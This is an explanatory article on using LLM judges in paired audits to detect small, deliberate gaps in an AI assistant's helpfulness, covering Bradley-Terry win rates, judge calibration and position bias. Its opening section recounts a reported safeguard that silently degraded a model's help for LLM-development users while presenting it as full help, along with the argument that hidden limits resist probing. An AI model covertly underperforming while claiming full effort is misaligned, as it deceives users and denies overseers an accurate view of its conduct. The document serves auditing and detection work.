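# Measuring small gaps in helpfulness with LLM judges in paired audits of AI assistants

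## What a paired audit measures

A paired audit sends an AI assistant matched prompts that differ in one feature, such as who the user is or what they want the answer for, and compares the answers. If one version of the prompts reliably gets worse answers, that feature reduces the help the user gets. Social scientists use the same design to study discrimination, by sending employers near-identical job applications under different names and counting the replies. The quality of an answer is harder to record than a reply, so auditors of AI assistants often use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted to compare or score answers. Its verdicts depend on the model, the prompt, the settings, the written criteria (the rubric) and the program that extracts the verdict from the model's output.

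The audits described here look for deliberate dilution, which is help that a model or its developer makes worse on purpose while presenting it as full help. Refusals and notices that a weaker model has taken over do not count, because the user can see them and go elsewhere. Dilution tends to be slight, since a badly broken answer would reveal it.

### The Claude Fable 5 safeguard

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a model named Claude Fable 5. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing and safeguards, stated that people using Fable 5 for "frontier LLM development" would get less effective help and would see no notice of this. Examples of such work were building pretraining pipelines, building distributed training infrastructure and designing chips for machine learning.

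Anthropic handled its other sensitive areas (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs) openly. A classifier, a program that sorts requests, sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. For LLM development, Fable 5 itself would still answer, and Anthropic named three ways to limit its help. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights that the developer can switch on when needed. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, and said Claude would still respond helpfully.

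The passage is no longer in the card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, reproduces it in full, and Willison (2026) copied most of it to his weblog the same day. Only a changelog entry of June 11 and a short section on model welfare remain on Anthropic's site. In that section, Anthropic describes the initial safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and mentions that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic says the version that shipped did not increase apparent distress in the model.

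Anthropic limited the help because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but a technical barrier would also restrict the people most willing to break those terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later added national security as a reason; for instance, the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own chips.

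The reason for hiding the limit came out only with the apology, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to get right. An invisible one can aim at a narrower target, with very few false positives, and ship sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI releases on his blog, explains the logic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*. A visible downgrade is an oracle: anyone can rephrase a request until the notice stops appearing, and to make up for this the developer has to block far more. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* applies the same reasoning to automated jailbreaking, in which a program tries many prompts and builds on those that get through. An answer that is merely a bit worse gives such a program very little to work with. It gives an auditor equally little, which is the difficulty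 that the rest of the method has to overcome. (The essay also asks why, if silence is so robust, Anthropic did not use it for cyberattacks, where misuse looks more serious. Anthropic's statement leaves that open.)

Critics objected to both the restriction and the silence about it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several reactions. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access appalling. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that only a small share of users was affected but was concerned about which users they were.

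The objections to silence bear more directly on auditing. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that users cannot report a false positive they cannot see, so the developer loses the complaints that had improved its earlier classifiers, and the safeguard could widen without outsiders noticing. Safety researchers whose work is close to LLM development could not tell whether they were affected. Mowshowitz argued that putting 3% of queries and 10% or 50% of organizations under suspicion is worse than visibly downgrading 0.3% of cases. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* found a plausible conflict with Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, under which Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it falls short. Forethought also noted that a developer could target a political party or a single person with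 the same technique without disclosing it.

Anthropic gave way on June 10, a day after the release, saying it had made the wrong tradeoff. It kept the restriction but said that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Programs that call the model directly would instead receive a reason for the refusal. The company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

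The practice became known because the developer wrote it down. No outsider appears to have measured it. The critics argued from the card's wording. Mowshowitz saw many confident claims on Twitter that the true rate was well above 0.03%, but he cites no measurement behind them. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the original safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, which the original passage expressly ruled out. The silent version was in service for a few days at most, which left little time for a careful test.

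*Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that outside evaluators studying the visible fallback could separate the tasks Fable 5 had answered alone from those where Opus 4.8 had supplied some or all of the response. They could not have done this with a silent safeguard. Fable 5 ranked highest on the tasks it answered alone, and its standing dropped significantly where evaluators scored refusals as failures.

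Anthropic could measure the effect of Fable 5's safeguards better than anyone else because it had Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights without the relevant safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic reports 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the task after a safety refusal in 20.9% of the Fable 5 trials, and the company attributes Fable 5's lower scores to such fallbacks. But only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, and readers of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about whether anyone else could detect the safeguards. One expected a capable state to recognise silently diluted answers within hours. Another doubted that somebody who had never seen the undiluted model's work on AI research could tell the difference. The second reader has the stronger case for single answers, because judging an answer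 to be worse requires something to compare it with. A paired audit provides that comparison by asking the same assistant nearly the same question in a way that should not trigger the dilution.

### The procedure

Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant gives weaker programming help to people who train language models. The audit then runs as follows.

1. **Write matched prompts.** One prompt contains a data-loading script that stalls, and explains that it feeds the pretraining of a large language model. Its twin contains the same script with the same fault, and explains that it feeds a model of river levels. The right fix is identical. Prompts with the suspected trigger make up the test condition, and their twins the control condition. (What else a control prompt must hold constant is a matter for the section on separating dilution from other causes.) The prompts have to aim at the suspected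 topic. At a rate of 0.03%, a sample of 1,000 ordinary requests has only a 26% chance of containing even one that the safeguard touches.
2. **Sample the answers.** An assistant composes its text by drawing one fragment after another at random from a list of likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The same prompt therefore yields a different answer each time. The auditor collects each answer in a fresh conversation under the same settings. Refusals and fallback notices go into a separate count, because they are disclosed.
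3. **Hide the labels.** The judge should not know which answer came from which condition. This takes more than deleting the words "test" and "control". If the judge sees the original prompts it can read the condition from them, so the auditor shows it a neutral version of the question, here the script and the fault without the purpose. An answer that mentions river levels still gives the game away, and the auditor has to edit out such remarks or choose tasks that do not invite them.
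4. **Collect the verdicts.** The judge reads both answers, applies the rubric and names the better one. The order in which it sees them matters enough that the auditor has to vary it.
5. **Average.** The share of pairs in which the judge prefers the control answer is the win rate. A tie counts as half a win. If the two conditions get equally good help and the judging is fair, the win rate should come out near 50%.
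6. **Test.** The auditor works out how often chance alone would produce a win rate at least this far from 50%. If the answer is "very rarely", chance is a poor explanation.

Step 4 describes pairwise scoring, where the judge sees two answers at once. In single-answer scoring, the judge grades each answer by itself, say from 1 to 10, and the auditor subtracts one grade from the other. This avoids any effect of the order in which the answers appear, and the auditor can reuse the grades in later comparisons, but the grades are coarse. If one answer omits a useful warning and the judge gives both an 8, the grades don't show the difference. A judge that sees both answers may still notice the missing warning. Since deliberate dilution probably consists of differences that small, pairwise scoring is the natural default, and the worked numbers below assume it.

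### From a win rate to a helpfulness gap

The quantity an auditor wants is the helpfulness gap, the average difference in quality between control answers and test answers. A win rate is only a count of verdicts, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each side a quality score and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between the scores:

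P(control answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

Here exp is the exponential function. With a gap of zero, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. With a gap of 0.2, exp(−0.2) is about 0.819, so the probability is 1/1.819, or about 0.55. Equivalently, the odds in favour of the control answer are exp(gap).

| Gap | Odds for the control answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 to 1 | 52.5% |
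| 0.2 | 1.22 to 1 | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 62.2% |
| 1.0 | 2.72 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 2.0 | 7.39 to 1 | 88.1% |

For small gaps, the win rate is approximately one half plus a quarter of the gap. An observed win rate w corresponds to a gap of ln(w/(1 − w)).

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same model on a different scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, so a real difference between models can be converted into these units. On GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks, Anthropic lists Elo scores of 1932 for Fable 5 and 1890 for Opus 4.8. If those scores follow the usual scale, the 42-point difference corresponds to a gap of 0.24 and a win rate of 56%. Replacing the newer model outright with the older one would then mean about six fewer wins in a hundred on similar work. A single user could easily fail to notice this. A commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent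 safeguards* described being moved to Opus 4.8 by the visible version of the safeguard while checking the mathematics of a preprint. The work was good, and the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

The size of the gap depends partly on how careful the judge is, because the gap isn't measured in a unit such as minutes saved or errors avoided. Suppose a careful judge prefers the control answer 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41. A careless judge that decides half its cases at random and otherwise agrees with the careful one prefers it 55% of the time, a gap of 0.20, on the same answers. Gaps from two audits are therefore comparable only if the judging was the same.

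An average can also hide how the dilution is distributed across prompts. A win rate of 54% could come from a gap of 0.16 on every prompt. It could also come from no gap on nine prompts in ten and a gap of 2.2 on the tenth, where the win rate would be 90% (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%). The Fable 5 safeguard relied on a classifier, so an auditor should have expected the uneven pattern, with some test prompts unaffected. An easy way to check is to look at win rates by topic as well as overall.

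### Why one pair proves nothing

If the true gap is 0.2, the judge will prefer the control answer in 55 of 100 pairs and the test answer in 45. Seeing the control answer win a single pair therefore reveals almost nothing, because that outcome has a probability of 55% if the assistant is diluting its help and 50% if it is not. Someone who starts with even odds of dilution should raise their estimate to only about 52%. A screenshot of one bad answer beside one good one is equally weak evidence, or weaker if the poster tried several times first.

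Averaging over many pairs makes a small gap easier to detect. Random differences in answer quality favor the control in some pairs and the diluted answer in others, so they tend to cancel, while the dilution's small effect is in the same direction every time. When there is no gap, the standard error of a win rate over n independent pairs is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of n, which is 5 points for 100 pairs and 1.6 points for 1,000.

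Winning 55 of 100 comparisons is unremarkable, because a fair coin would land at least that far from an even split in about 37% of runs of 100 flips. Winning 550 of 1,000 is the same win rate, but a fair coin would land that far from even in only about 0.2% of runs of 1,000 flips. The number of prompts to plan for depends on the size of the gap the audit is meant to detect, and a later section gives the calculation.

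Only errors that favor neither side cancel in this way. If the judge tends to score answers higher for being long and the test answers are shorter, adding more pairs will make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The comparison also can't detect anything that affects both conditions equally. Earlier in 2026, Goldman writes, developers complained that quiet changes to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had degraded its performance. If such a change makes every answer worse by the same amount, the win rate stays at 50%, and detecting the change requires comparing new answers with ones saved before it.

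## How small a difference an LLM judge can detect

A win rate near 50% can mean either that the assistant treats both conditions alike or that the judge cannot detect the difference. The audit's results can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers. An auditor therefore has to test the judge beforehand on pairs whose right verdict is undisputed. Null pairs contain no difference in quality, so any preference between the answers is false. In planted pairs, the auditor has made one answer worse by a known amount, so the judge should choose the other.

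The test applies to the judge's whole set-up. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) says that changing any part of it, even the parser that extracts the verdicts, creates a new judge that needs a new test. One model in the paper's experiments completed all 612 comparisons but wrapped 211 verdicts in code-formatting marks. The parser rejected those verdicts, and the researchers drew no conclusions about that judge.

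### Null pairs

The simplest null pair is the same answer twice, and the correct verdict is a tie. The prompt has to allow ties, or the judge must pick a winner. Usami and colleagues call a preference between duplicates "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

The main experiment used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public collection of prompts with answers labelled better or worse. Two Qwen models acted as judges, each under a neutral prompt and a strict one, giving four combinations. Each combination judged 102 duplicate pairs and preferred neither answer in any of them. This supports an upper limit of 2.9% on the error rate, rather than a rate of zero, because a judge that errs on 2.9% of duplicates would still make no mistakes on 102 of them about one time in twenty.

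Blank answers need separate treatment. In an earlier, smaller experiment by the same group, the model Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text, but it named a winner in all 80 comparisons between two empty answers or two answers made only of spaces. Pooling the ordinary and blank pairs gives a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate was 0% for ordinary text and 100% for blanks. Failed requests can leave blanks in an auditor's data too, so it is best to remove them before judging.

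Different answers of equal quality are a harder test than duplicates, because a judge can recognise identical text without assessing its quality. The smaller experiment included 60 such pairs, in which both answers met the same list of requirements in different words. The three judges had called every ordinary duplicate a tie, but on these pairs they named a winner in 100%, 99.2% and 25.8% of comparisons. Many of these verdicts depended on which answer came first (see the next section). In 27 of the 60 pairs, though, Qwen2.5-14B preferred the same answer in either order. Perhaps that answer was slightly better in a way the list didn't cover.

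This requires somebody to establish that two different answers are equally good, which is difficult in practice. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) treats two answers as equal when their average scores from two other LLM judges differ by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. That is too circular for calibration, since any difference too small for those two judges to detect would count as no difference. Usami and colleagues were stricter and excluded 51 pairs of supposedly equal benchmark answers because no human had confirmed that they were equal.

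Programming tasks provide firmer evidence. The same group wrote 96 small tasks, each with two correct functions that looked different and one faulty function, and checked the functions on every permitted input. Three newer judges rated all 96 equivalent pairs as ties in both orders. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, also chose the correct function over the faulty one every time. The tasks came from only eight simple templates, so the result is weak evidence about longer answers that mix code with explanation.

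### Planted pairs and the detection curve

To find out how small a loss the judge notices, the auditor needs planted pairs of several sizes. A convenient way to build them is a ladder, on which each lower answer lacks one more requirement. For the stalled data-loading script from the procedure above, the full answer might meet five:

1. It names the cause of the stall.
2. It gives corrected code.
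3. It explains why the fault appears only with large files.
4. It shows how to check that the fix works.
5. It warns that the fix uses more memory.

The next answer down leaves out the warning, the one below it also leaves out the check, and so on. Every answer contains all the required elements of those beneath it, so there is no dispute about which is better as far as the list goes. (The answers should also have nearly the same length, for reasons that belong to the section on length.)

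The auditor shows the judge pairs of answers that differ in how many requirements they miss, presents each pair in both orders, and records how often the judge chooses the fuller answer. The detection curve plots this rate against the number of missing requirements. Usami and colleagues count ties as misses and define the judge's resolution as the smallest gap at which it chooses correctly at least 75% of the time. The 75% threshold is a convention, halfway between chance (50%) and a perfect score when the judge always names a winner.

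Suppose a judge chooses correctly in 58%, 71%, 83%, 92% and 97% of pairs as the gap grows from one requirement to five. By linear interpolation, its accuracy reaches 75% at a gap of about 2.3 requirements, which is the judge's resolution. With 100 independent pairs at each gap size, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Accuracy rises by 12 points between two and three requirements, so the resolution is uncertain by roughly a third of a requirement in either direction. Pairs from the same task are not independent, so writing more tasks is better than reusing a few.

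In the smaller experiment by Usami and colleagues, the ladder had ten tasks with five requirements each. Under the ordinary prompt, the three judges performed as follows.

| Judge | Names a winner between duplicates | Names a winner between different, equal answers | Chooses correctly, gap of one requirement | Chooses correctly, gap of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 40 | 100% | 61% | 100% |
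| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 of 40 | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 40 | 25.8% | 94% | 100% |

All three judges have the same result in the duplicates column, but their ability to find a missing requirement ranges from poor to perfect. Llama's 61% overstates its ability, because it always named a winner between equal answers and would be right half the time by guessing alone. If it recognised the gap in a share r of pairs and guessed in the rest, then r + (1 − r)/2 = 0.61, so r = 0.22. Qwen2.5-14B named a winner between equal answers almost as often but found every missing requirement, so a high rate of false preferences doesn't show that a judge is insensitive.

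The curve also helps predict what an audit would find. If dilution removed one requirement from a tenth of the test answers and left the rest unchanged, and the fuller answer was shown first half the time, Qwen2.5-14B would give a win rate of 55% (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100%). Llama-3.1-8B would give 51.1% if its misses are wrong choices, and an auditor would need far more prompts to distinguish that from chance.

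Both Qwen judges passed the 75% mark on the first rung, so the experiment shows only that their resolution is one requirement or finer. Dilution could easily be subtler than the loss of a whole requirement. For example, an assistant might keep the warning about memory but drop the figure that makes it useful. An auditor worried about such losses should add half-steps to the ladder that weaken a requirement without removing it. The three judges are also small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores don't show how well a current model would do.

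### False preferences against missed gaps

Telling a judge to name a winner only when it is sure can reduce false preferences, but it can also make the judge miss small real gaps. When Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt of this kind, its false preferences between different but equal answers fell from 25.8% to zero. Its correct choices at a gap of one requirement also fell, from 94% to 50%, and the lost choices became ties.

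Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates two reasons why this could happen. The judge may have become worse at telling the answers apart, or it may simply demand more evidence before it speaks up. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas for the two quantities:

sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

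Here z turns a rate into a distance on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.94) is 1.55. A hit is a correct choice in a planted pair, and a false alarm is any choice in a null pair. This is an approximation, because a hit also requires picking the right side. A positive criterion means the judge tends to avoid choosing. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-32B has a sensitivity of 1.55 + 0.65 = 2.20 and a criterion of −0.45.

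Under the strict prompt, the false-alarm rate is zero and z(0) is infinite, so calculating sensitivity requires a substitute rate. A common choice is half an error in the 120 comparisons, or 0.4%, which gives a sensitivity of 2.64. The true rate could also be as high as 4.9%, the upper limit after no errors in 60 pairs, which would give a sensitivity of 1.66. The judge clearly became more cautious, with a criterion of at least 0.8, but it is unclear whether it also became better or worse at telling answers apart. Usami and colleagues likewise decline to claim that its resolution stayed the same. Confidence ratings would help settle this. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that each level of confidence works as a separate threshold, so one set of ratings shows hits and false alarms at several degrees of caution.

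The main experiment repeated the comparison on ordinary benchmark answers. Besides the 102 duplicates, each judge compared the better answer for each task with a worse one of similar length, in both orders, for a total of 204 comparisons per prompt. The neutral prompt asked for the response that better answers the request. The strict prompt told the judge to choose a response only if it was materially better in quality, and to treat small differences in wording or style as ties.

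| Judge and prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict (one verdict unreadable) | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |

Usami and colleagues decided in advance that the lower confidence limit for the rate of correct choices must reach 75%. Both judges met this threshold with the neutral prompt but missed it with the strict one, where the limits were 53.9% and 74.5%. All four combinations of judge and prompt had a perfect record on duplicates, but so would a program that answers "tie" to everything. An auditor who tested only duplicates would therefore have approved a judge that finds the better answer 59% of the time.

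The strict prompt affected judges differently, so the trade-off has to be measured separately for each one. Under that prompt, Qwen2.5-32B made fewer right and wrong choices and declared more ties, as a more cautious judge would. Qwen3.6-35B made more wrong choices, which caution alone doesn't explain. Two newer judges given the same tasks lost only 1.0 and 2.5 points under the strict prompt. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases under the neutral prompt.

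In a paired audit, false preferences add scatter, but a larger sample can make up for this as long as they favour neither condition. Ties reduce scatter, which is an advantage of a strict judge prompt. But if the judge calls a tie whenever the gap is as small as the one under investigation, no sample, however large, will reveal it. The sensible way to choose a judge prompt is to try it on planted gaps of that size.

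### Noticing real losses and ignoring harmless edits

The two answers in a paired audit differ in wording and layout, and one may also be less helpful. A useful judge must detect the loss of helpfulness and ignore the other differences. Two recent tools test both abilities.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND Corporation tool that rewrites existing answers. Some rewrites reverse the right verdict, for example by making an acceptable answer break the rubric. Others change only the spacing, wording or length. The researchers tried four judges on FORTRESS, a benchmark of requests that could threaten public safety. On average, the judges gave the right verdict for 50% of the reversed answers and 73% to 83% of those with altered spacing, so they were better at ignoring these harmless edits than at noticing real changes. The pattern did not hold on HarmBench,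 another set of harmful requests, where the judges scored 63% on reversed answers and 50% to 62% on altered spacing. Each test used only about ten answers, so the individual percentages are rough.

Dev and colleagues also edited records of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 planted violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 16 corrected records. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. Each model made 6 errors in 32 records, so both have an overall accuracy of 81%. Because that figure doesn't show which kind of error a judge tends to make, an auditor looking for small losses needs the two error rates separately.

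*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool that also varies the judge's own prompt and rubric. Three judges graded conversations from 1 to 10. Gemma 3 4B was the steadiest, changing its verdict after fewer than 3% of harmless edits, but it detected only about half of the real degradations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected about two thirds and changed its verdict after 12% of harmless edits. A judge that detects very little is also steady, so steadiness alone is a poor reason to choose one.

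A highly accurate judge can still miss small losses in quality. On school mathematics problems, where the judge only marks answers as right or wrong, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the correct mark 98% of the time but detected only 49% to 68% of the planted degradations. Gemma 3 4B was 90% accurate and detected about 10%. A pass-or-fail verdict leaves little room to record a small loss. Single-answer scores can also be coarse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a judge used only about 20 distinct values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Comparing the two answers directly nearly always produced a preference and recovered some of the lost information.

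MAWILE has no degradation test for judges that compare two answers. Damaging the better of two unrelated answers may still leave it better, so there is no fixed right verdict. A ladder avoids this by comparing an answer with a reduced version of itself.

Unlike these tests, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on omissions, which are probably the most natural form of dilution. The researchers asked a model to delete one essential condition from a correct answer, such as a legal exception or a medical contraindication, while making the text still look complete. In the ordinary version of their test, most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most kinds of error. The researchers then had another model make the pairs harder by adding a minor flaw to the complete answer and one or two true statements to the incomplete one.

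Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge overall on the harder pairs, now chose the complete answer in 36.7% of the omission cases. The seven judges ranged from 33.3% to 56.7%, where guessing would give 50% because the prompt allowed no ties. There were only 30 such pairs, and the confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 23% to 52%. The judges may have given the two extra facts in the incomplete answer more weight than the caveat it left out, and readers could disagree about whether such an answer is worse. Still, a developer could try to hide an omission by padding the answer this way.

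Averages over many kinds of task can hide the same weakness. Usami and colleagues tested one judge on 485 more tasks. Under the strict prompt, it met both of their requirements and chose correctly 80% of the time. But on the tasks about following precise instructions, it chose correctly in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%). An auditor who studies such requests should calibrate the judge on them rather than rely on an overall score.

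### Whether planted flaws are too easy

Flaws that an auditor plants may be easier to spot than those a developer hides. Deleting an item from a list leaves a distinct gap, whereas a steering vector, one of the methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5, might make the whole answer a little vaguer.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) provides direct evidence for this worry. Venkat and Anjali studied a system that answers questions from databases and withholds answers that fail its checks. When they planted errors of kinds that an LLM judge was supposed to catch, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the altered answers. It withheld only 43.7% of its own wrong answers and 35.7% of its correct ones, so it barely distinguished real mistakes from correct answers. Another model decided which answers were wrong, and the real mistakes may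 have been of different kinds from the planted ones, but the gap between the detection rates is large. Venkat and Anjali advise reporting the rates for planted and real errors side by side.

Two smaller findings suggest why. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model searching documents for planted errors found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 statements with their meaning reversed, which were more plausible. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mistakes written by a model were tidier than those of real students. Faulty conditions and boundary errors made up 68% of the model's mistakes, whereas 28% of the students' programs had faults that fitted none of the categories.

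The size of a planted flaw also depends on which model writes it. In *MAWILE*, replacing the model that wrote the edits changed the detection of degradations by 7.5 points on average, but the response to harmless edits by only 0.5. Li and colleagues found that flaws written by a Claude model were up to 40 points harder to detect than those written by GPT-4o, even though both sets had the same subtlety rating. Auditors therefore cannot assume that a flaw described as "one requirement missing" is the same size in different tests.

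The objection to easy calibration tests matters only when the audit finds no gap. The auditor may then claim only that the judge would have detected flaws like the planted ones. If the audit finds a reliable gap, an easy test does not undermine it, because a judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would not consistently favour the control condition, provided that the order of the answers is balanced. The judge may still have responded to something such as length or tone, but an easy test doesn't make that more likely. Easy flaws also help rule out unsuitable judges, since a judge that misses an obvious omission is unlikely to detect a subtle one.

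Auditors can make the planted pairs more realistic by copying the suspected method. They can instruct a model to hold back slightly, or apply a steering vector or extra training to a model whose weights are public. The resulting answers have weaknesses spread throughout. The auditor then knows which answer was weakened but not by how much, and needs a separate measure, such as hidden tests for code or expert ratings. People should also inspect the results. Dev and colleagues had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records in which a model had planted violations, largely because the model's safety training interfered with the task.

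Researchers can also check a judge against pairs that people have already compared. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats human preferences as the truth and measures the judge's agreement separately for cases where people favoured one side and cases where they favoured the other. A single agreement figure would not show that a judge is reliable in only one direction.

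The planted flaws should also be in the part of the answer where dilution would do harm. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) had seven models rate software with subtle, normal or heavy planted faults. From subtle to heavy faults, the ratings fell by 0.15 to 0.25 when the faults were in the documentation, but by only 0.05 to 0.12 when they were in the code. If the test answers for the data-loading script differed only in how much explanation was missing, the judge could therefore seem better at detecting a bad fix than it is.

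## Position bias when two answers are nearly equal

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of content. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured it by swapping the order of the answers and counting how often the judge still chose the same one. The judges it tested, including early GPT-4, are long out of date, but this check is still standard. In a paired audit, position bias can create a false gap if the control answers always come first, and it can also hide a real one.

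### Why order matters most for close pairs

The Bradley-Terry model from the first section needs one more term, a position effect β that helps whichever answer comes first:

P(control answer wins when shown first) = σ(gap + β)

P(control answer wins when shown second) = σ(gap − β)

As before, σ(x) stands for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) recounts that Davidson and Beaver added order effects to the model in 1977. Take a judge with β = 2, which chooses the first of two equally good answers 88% of the time. If the gap is 4, the control answer wins 99.8% of the time when shown first and 88% when shown second, so the order seldom changes the outcome. If the gap is 0.2, it wins 90% of the time when shown first and 14% when shown second. The position effect is the same in both cases, but a quality gap of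 0.2 is too small to outweigh it.

Real judges follow this pattern. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between two answers and only a little on the length of the texts. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) gives the clearest figures, because it used texts whose distance from each other was known. Its main collection, CLEAR, is a set of school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. Six judges compared pairs drawn from 200 of these passages, each pair in both orders. The table shows how often a judge chose the same passage both times, for the quarter of pairs closest together in the teachers' ranking and the quarter farthest apart.

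| Judge | Same choice, closest quarter | Same choice, farthest quarter | Share of all flips that favoured the first text | Correlation with the teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 0.83 |

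When the order of two passages is swapped, GPT-5.4-mini almost never changes its verdict if the passages differ widely in quality, but it does so for a third of close pairs. Gemma-3-4B changes its verdict on nine in ten close pairs, always favoring the passage shown first.

The direction of the bias can also change with the task. On a second collection, of student essays, only 3% of GPT-5.4-mini's flips and 2% of each Ministral model's flips favoured the first text. An auditor therefore has to measure a judge's position bias on the audit's own kind of question, with the audit's own prompt, rather than look it up and subtract it.

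### The order swap

The usual remedy is to judge every pair twice.

1. **Make two separate calls.** One shows the control answer first and the other shows the test answer first, each in a fresh conversation. Which call runs first should be random. Usami and colleagues used a fixed schedule in their initial experiment and note that a drift in the service over time could then pass for an effect of order.
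2. **Translate the verdicts.** "First" and "second" become "control" and "test". The record should keep the order as well, because a bare list of winners no longer contains the information needed to estimate the position effect.
3. **Compare the two verdicts.** If the same content wins twice, the judge has a preference that survives the swap. If the same slot wins twice, the two verdicts point to different answers and the pair is unresolved. If one verdict is a tie and the other names a winner, the evidence is weaker but still leans one way. The auditor can score it as three quarters of a win, or follow the stricter rule of *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) and treat any pair with a tie as unresolved. The choice should be made before the data come in.

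Suppose the true gap is 0.2 and the judge with β = 2 compares 1,000 pairs in both orders, never declaring a tie. The control answer wins in both orders with a probability of 0.900 × 0.142, or in about 128 pairs. The test answer wins in both orders in about 86 pairs. In the other 786, the judge picks the same slot both times, nearly always the first.

Most of the pairs are unresolved. One of three common ways to treat them is to count each as a tie, which gives a win rate of (128 + 393) / 1,000 = 52.1%, the same as the plain average over all 2,000 verdicts. Without position bias, the rate would have been 55.0%.

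Dropping the unresolved pairs leaves 128 wins out of 214, or 60%. This looks like a larger gap than the true one, and in a sense it is. To stay in the sample an answer has to win twice, so its odds are multiplied:

odds = exp(gap + β) × exp(gap − β) = exp(2 × gap)

The position effect cancels, and half the logarithm of 128/86 gives the true gap of 0.2. An auditor who reports the 60% as an ordinary win rate would imply a gap of 0.4, twice the true value. This doubling assumes that the two verdicts are independent once the gap and the order are accounted for. If the judge also consistently favors one particular answer in a pair, the implied gap is between one and two times the true gap, and the auditor can't determine the exact factor.

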